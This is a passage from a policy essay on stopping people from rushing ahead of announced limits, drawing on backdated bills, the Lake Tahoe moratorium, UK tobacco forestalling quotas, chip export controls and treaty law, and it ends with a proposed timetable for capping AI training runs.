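The drawback is that officials have to decide what to exempt before they can openly ask what exists. Bush said there were more than 60 stem cell lines, but only about 20 ever became available to researchers. Those lines had also been in contact with mouse cells, which made them less suitable for treating patients. Scientists who relied on federal money had to work with them until President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009.

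Laws take time to pass, but a legislature can make one apply from the day it was proposed, as governments often do when they close a tax loophole. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, so a backdated cap could not make it a crime to have trained a model before the law passed. It could probably still restrict what developers do with those models afterward.

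Backdating can reverse a developer's reason to hurry. Suppose a model costs 100 to train and is worth 300, and that a bill to ban such runs has a 40 percent chance of passing. A developer can train now, or wait for the vote and train only if the bill fails. The table shows the average gain from each choice:

| Type of bill | Train now | Wait for the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Applies only to later runs | 200 | 0.6 × 200 = 120 |
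| Also bans using models trained after the bill's announcement | 0.6 × 300 − 100 = 80 | 0.6 × 200 = 120 |

The developer gains 80 by hurrying under the ordinary bill and loses 40 by hurrying under the backdated one. A developer would still hurry under the backdated bill if it expected to lose more than 40 to its competitors by waiting.

### Freezing activity while officials write the rules

A government can temporarily stop an activity while it works out permanent rules, so that people do not in the meantime create the problem the rules are meant to prevent.

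The best-known American case concerns Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. Sediment from roads and buildings near the shore was washing into the lake, feeding algae and clouding its clear water. Firestone (2003), in *Temporary Moratoria and Regulatory Takings Jurisprudence After Tahoe-Sierra*, recounts that the two states adopted an agreement in 1980 that halted development until a regional agency had written a new plan, because building in the meantime might, in the agreement's words, "absorb the entire capability of the region for further development". When the agency realised it would miss its deadline, it imposed its own freezes, which stopped construction on some land for 32 months.

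Landowners sued, arguing that even a temporary ban on all building counted as taking private property for public use, for which the US Constitution requires the government to pay. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled against them six to three.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, considered the property as a whole, including its future. An owner who can't build for 32 months has not lost all use of the land, because it regains its value when the freeze ends. He also distinguished restricting how land is used from occupying it. Automatically paying owners for every temporary restriction could also mean paying them for ordinary waits for building permits, and would make regulation "a luxury few governments could afford".

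Stevens also reasoned that if such freezes were expensive, officials might rush their planning or stop using them, and landowners would then have a reason to build quickly before a plan was ready. The Daily Journal's *Tahoe-Sierra Will Encourage Use of State's Moratorium Law* cites the Court's observation that a freeze protects each owner from hasty building by the neighbours.

Under the decision, a government may still owe owners compensation for a freeze. Courts have to weigh the economic loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the character of the government's action. Firestone notes that some Tahoe owners might have won if they had sued over their own lots instead of challenging the freeze in general. Stevens added that a freeze of more than a year may deserve special scepticism.

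Freezes also tend to last longer than planned. The Tahoe agency finished its plan eight months late, in 1984, and California immediately challenged it as too weak. A court then blocked the plan until 1987. In his dissent, excerpted in *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III* (2002), Chief Justice William Rehnquist accepted that short planning delays need no compensation, but he counted this ban as lasting almost six years.

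A freeze has to start without warning, or people will rush to act before it begins. Around Minneapolis, many local governments adopted freezes because landowners were hurrying to act "under the wire" before new land-use plans took effect, according to FindLaw's *Metropolitan Council and Cities Scramble to Complete Comprehensive Plans*.

### Rationing before the date

If people already expect a limit, officials can restrict how much of the activity anyone does before it takes effect. The UK does this when it plans to raise tobacco duty. Companies pay the duty when they release cigarettes from their warehouses, so they can save money by releasing extra stock just before an increase, which the British call forestalling.

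The *Tobacco Products Duty Act 1979* lets officials restrict releases for up to three months before an expected rise. HMRC's *Excise Notice 85c* (2024), from the UK tax authority, sets out how this worked in autumn 2024. HMRC assumed that duty would rise on 30 October and limited releases from 1 September. It calculated each company's quota from its average daily releases over the twelve months to 30 June, multiplied by 60 days and reduced by 10 percent. A company that had released 366 million cigarettes in that year, or a million a day, could release

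1,000,000 × 60 × 0.9 = 54 million

over the two months. It could release no more than 60 percent of this, or 32.4 million, in either month.

The monthly limit matters because companies can obey an overall quota and still rush out their stock. *Section 56* (2015), an official note on a change to the law, says that manufacturers had kept within their quotas but released much of their stock in March, just before the annual Budget. If HMRC finds out that a company has broken the current limits, the company can owe twice the duty it avoided, or one and a half times that duty if it admits the breach in time. Both penalties are more than the company could save by cheating.

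The rations themselves can be announced in advance. In 2015 HMRC planned to publish them 150 days before they began. A company could release extra cigarettes during those months, but it would have to pay the duty and store the stock for much longer.

Quotas can cause problems when plans change. ACS, a British trade body for shopkeepers, complained that limits might stay in place after the government had cancelled a Budget. It warned that shops could run short near Christmas and customers might turn to illegal sellers. Quotas based on past sales also favour established companies, so HMRC considers recent importers separately.

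A similar quota could have restrained the H20 rush of early 2025. At 90 percent of the 2024 pace, Nvidia would have delivered about 180,000 H20s in the ten weeks before the limit, instead of up to 380,000. The quota would have confirmed that a limit was coming, but buyers could have done little about it. Even this quota might have been too high, since Chinese companies were already preparing for a limit in 2024.

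### Limiting use instead of purchase

Stockpiling is worthwhile only if people can still use what they bought after the limit begins. The main US bill after the Sandy Hook shooting would have let people keep the semi-automatic rifles they already owned. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia's governments banned most civilians from possessing such rifles, including those they already had, and paid owners for about 650,000 guns.

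The US rule of November 2026 applies this method to chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule binds whoever holds the hardware, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it.

A government could ban companies from selling or running any AI model trained beyond the limit after the limit was announced. A developer that rushed to train such a model before the limit took effect could not legally use it. But the ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on training, because running a model takes far less computing than training it, and anyone with a copy of the model's files can run it.

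### Duties between signing a treaty and applying it

Countries usually need months or years to ratify a treaty, so they cannot introduce one by surprise. Jus and Meier recount that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took from 1997 to 2005 to enter into force.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers part of this gap. A country that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. Once it has ratified, the duty continues until the treaty enters into force, unless that takes unreasonably long.

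In December 1993 the European Community imposed a 4.9 percent duty on gearboxes from an Opel factory in Austria. A trade agreement that both sides had already approved was due to ban such duties twelve days later. In 1997 a European court annulled the duty, relying partly on the principle of good faith behind Article 18.

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers only limited protection against racing before a treaty takes effect. A country that has signed may still do many things the treaty will later forbid, as long as they do not defeat its purpose. If the treaty is meant to prevent the creation of superintelligence, a training run that might produce it would probably defeat that purpose, but an ordinary run slightly above the cap might not. Article 18 also binds governments rather than companies, and a government can end its duty by announcing that it won't join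 the treaty, as the United States did with the International Criminal Court in 2002. Article 18 does not apply before signature, while countries are still negotiating.

Negotiators can close more of the gap by agreeing on a separate standstill during the talks. Article 25 of the same convention also lets countries apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Countries could therefore use a treaty on AI training to cap large runs from the day they signed it, if their own laws allowed it.

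### Triggers instead of dates

A limit can also start, change or end when a specified event happens. The final Lake Tahoe plan of 1987 used this method to reopen land to building gradually. Scientists scored each vacant lot on how well it could bear a house, and owners of high-scoring lots could build at once. Kahn explains in *Lake Tahoe Clarity and Takings Jurisprudence* that the agency could lower the required score only after public bodies had bought enough of the sensitive lots in a county. The number of low-scoring lots left had to fall to 20 percent of the county's original number of sensitive lots in California, or 33 percent in Nevada.

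This gave owners no deadline to beat. But the owners depended on purchases by others, and the results differed widely. By 2002 the required score had fallen nearly to its minimum in the two Nevada counties but had not changed in California, where owners had gone to court over the wait. Kahn was a lawyer for the agency, so he had reason to describe its system favourably.

A trigger also shifts the dispute from when a limit starts to whether the triggering event has happened, so whoever measures the event needs to be independent of the companies that gain or lose from it. If the event depends on a single company's conduct, that company can delay it, for example by testing its model late.

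### What notice is good for

Notice gives companies time to adjust before a rule binds them, which is the purpose of the 30-day wait in US law. Adjusting in a hurry usually costs more. Jus and Meier cite the economist Peter Kennedy, who argued that overly hasty emission cuts raise the cost of compliance. A sudden limit may also do unintended harm, for example if a hospital or an electricity company depends on an AI service that the developer has to withdraw the same day.

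Open consultation also gives officials a chance to find mistakes. In 2019 the Supreme Court said that notice and comment gives people "fair warning" and gives agencies an opportunity to avoid errors. The chip rule of October 2022 shows how serious an error can be, since Nvidia designed a legal alternative to its restricted chip within weeks. Consultation might have revealed the gap, though companies that could profit from a gap have little reason to point it out and are much more likely to tell officials where a rule is too strict.

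An agency can take comments after an interim final rule has started, but it may not respond to them or replace the rule. The Congressional Research Service cites a count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, which found that agencies never replaced 69 percent of interim final rules under President Obama and 82 percent in Donald Trump's first term. GAO found that agencies had not responded to comments on about a third of the major rules they issued this way between 2003 and 2010.

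Fairness is another reason to give notice. A company may have bought equipment, hired staff and signed contracts while this was legal. Bringing a published date forward, as the US government did for Nvidia in October 2023, hurts those who relied on the original date. But a government can also be fair by exempting past investments or compensating people for them. At Lake Tahoe, owners who could not build received development rights they could sell to people with more suitable land.

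Some limits work only if other countries join in, and their governments need time to negotiate and change their laws. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines took months for this reason. Allies who are surprised by a limit may also be less willing to help next time.

Credible notice can lead people to comply early, as American power plants did before the sulphur cap of 1995, or to stop investing in the activity being limited. It does little to restrain someone who can finish that activity within weeks, so notice is most useful for the later steps of a limit and most harmful just before the first one.

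### Threats that come to nothing

A government that keeps threatening a limit without imposing one can get the worst of both approaches. Buyers stock up because the limit may come, and nothing restricts them in the meantime. The earlier example had buyers who normally install 80,000 chips a month and can get another 40,000 by hurrying. Twelve months after the first threat, they would have received:

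| Policy | Chips received in 12 months |
|---|---|
| No threat and no limit | 960,000 |
| Limit at once | 0 |
| Limit after six months' notice | 720,000 |
| Threat all year, no limit | 1,440,000 |

The threat alone increases purchases by half. If the government drops the idea for good, buyers can use up their reserve and order less, which offsets much of the increase over time. American importers did this after each vote on China's tariffs. If the government imposes the limit, buyers start with 480,000 chips in reserve, enough for six months at their normal pace.

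Failed threats also make the next one less believable, and people may then stop adapting before they stop stockpiling. In the earlier examples, a buyer stocked up if the chance of a limit was above 25 percent, and a firm adapted its products early if it was above 30 percent. Suppose both put the chance at 40 percent the first time and, after the government backs down, at 28 percent the next. The buyer will still stockpile, but the firm will no longer adapt its products early.

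The order could be reversed if the costs were different, and a government with a very poor record might cause neither response. Jus and Meier found that even a single postponement speeds up extraction, which is a further reason for caution. But their finding applies to owners of a limited resource, so it supports the argument about chips only by analogy.

### A timetable for a cap on training runs

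Suppose Congress has given an agency the power to limit training runs, with an exemption from advance notice like the one for export controls. The agency wants to stop runs above 10²⁶ operations immediately and to lower the limit to 10²⁵ after three years. It could combine the methods like this:

| When | Announced | Frozen | Phased in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The whole timetable | New runs above 10²⁶ operations, and use of models from such runs | Quotas for runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ |
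| Day 7 | | Any run above 10²⁶ that its developer has not registered | |
| Day 60 | Public comments close | | |
| Day 180 | Permanent rule | Freeze ends, or continues once for up to 90 days | Licences for runs above 10²⁶ |
| Year 3 | | | Limit falls to 10²⁵, quotas and licences end |

The freeze begins without notice because some developers could use a notice period to complete large training runs. Under the earlier assumptions, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. With 90 days' notice, a developer that had that many chips and had its runs ready could complete three runs of that size.

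Developers would have a week to register runs already under way, and the agency could let them finish any run that was at least half complete on day 0. For example, a developer that planned 2 × 10²⁶ operations and had performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ by then could complete the rest in about 23 days. One that had performed only 2 × 10²⁵ would have to stop at 10²⁶. The halfway threshold is arbitrary, but developers couldn't rush to meet it because day 0 would already have passed. They could falsify their records, so inspectors would need to copy computer logs and electricity data in the first few days.

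The quotas deal with a different rush. Everyone would know from day 0 that runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would become illegal in three years, and developers might fit in as many as possible before then. The agency could follow the tobacco formula and allow each developer 90 percent of the computing it had used for such runs in the previous year. A developer that had used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would get

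1.2 × 10²⁶ × 0.9 = 1.08 × 10²⁶

a year. If it could use at most 15 percent of this in any month, it could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the last month before the limit fell. Without a quota, 100,000 H100s could perform more than six times as many.

This would slow legitimate work too. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which those chips could finish in two weeks, would take more than three months. The agency would also need to set aside part of the total for new companies, which have no past use to base a quota on.

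Three years' notice of the lower limit gives investors time to change their plans. A company considering a data centre for very large training runs would know that it could use the centre for such runs for only a year or two after construction. The company could cancel the project or design the centre to run existing models instead.

The freeze would last at most 270 days, less than the one-year mark Stevens mentioned. Owners could still use their chips throughout for smaller runs and for serving customers, so they would have a weaker claim to compensation than the Tahoe landowners. However, *Tahoe-Sierra* was about land, and a court could treat computers or half-trained models differently.

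If news of the plan leaked before day 0, the agency would have to act early. It could prepare a short order for the few developers able to train above 10²⁶ operations and send it within hours, much as BIS restricted Nvidia's chips by letter. If no existing law allowed the limit, Congress would first have to debate a bill in public, which would give developers warning. The best alternative to a surprise limit would then be to backdate the cut-off to the day the bill was introduced.

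Other governments would need to impose similar limits, or developers could move their largest runs abroad. Telling those governments in advance would increase the risk of a leak, so the agency might inform close allies only shortly before day 0 and negotiate with the rest during the freeze. If those talks led to a treaty, the signatories could apply its cap provisionally as soon as they signed.

If the agency needs to postpone the lower limit, for example because the talks are going slowly, it should extend the quotas by the same length of time, as HMRC can when a duty rise comes late. Otherwise developers would get an unrestricted period in which to do the runs that the lower limit was meant to stop.
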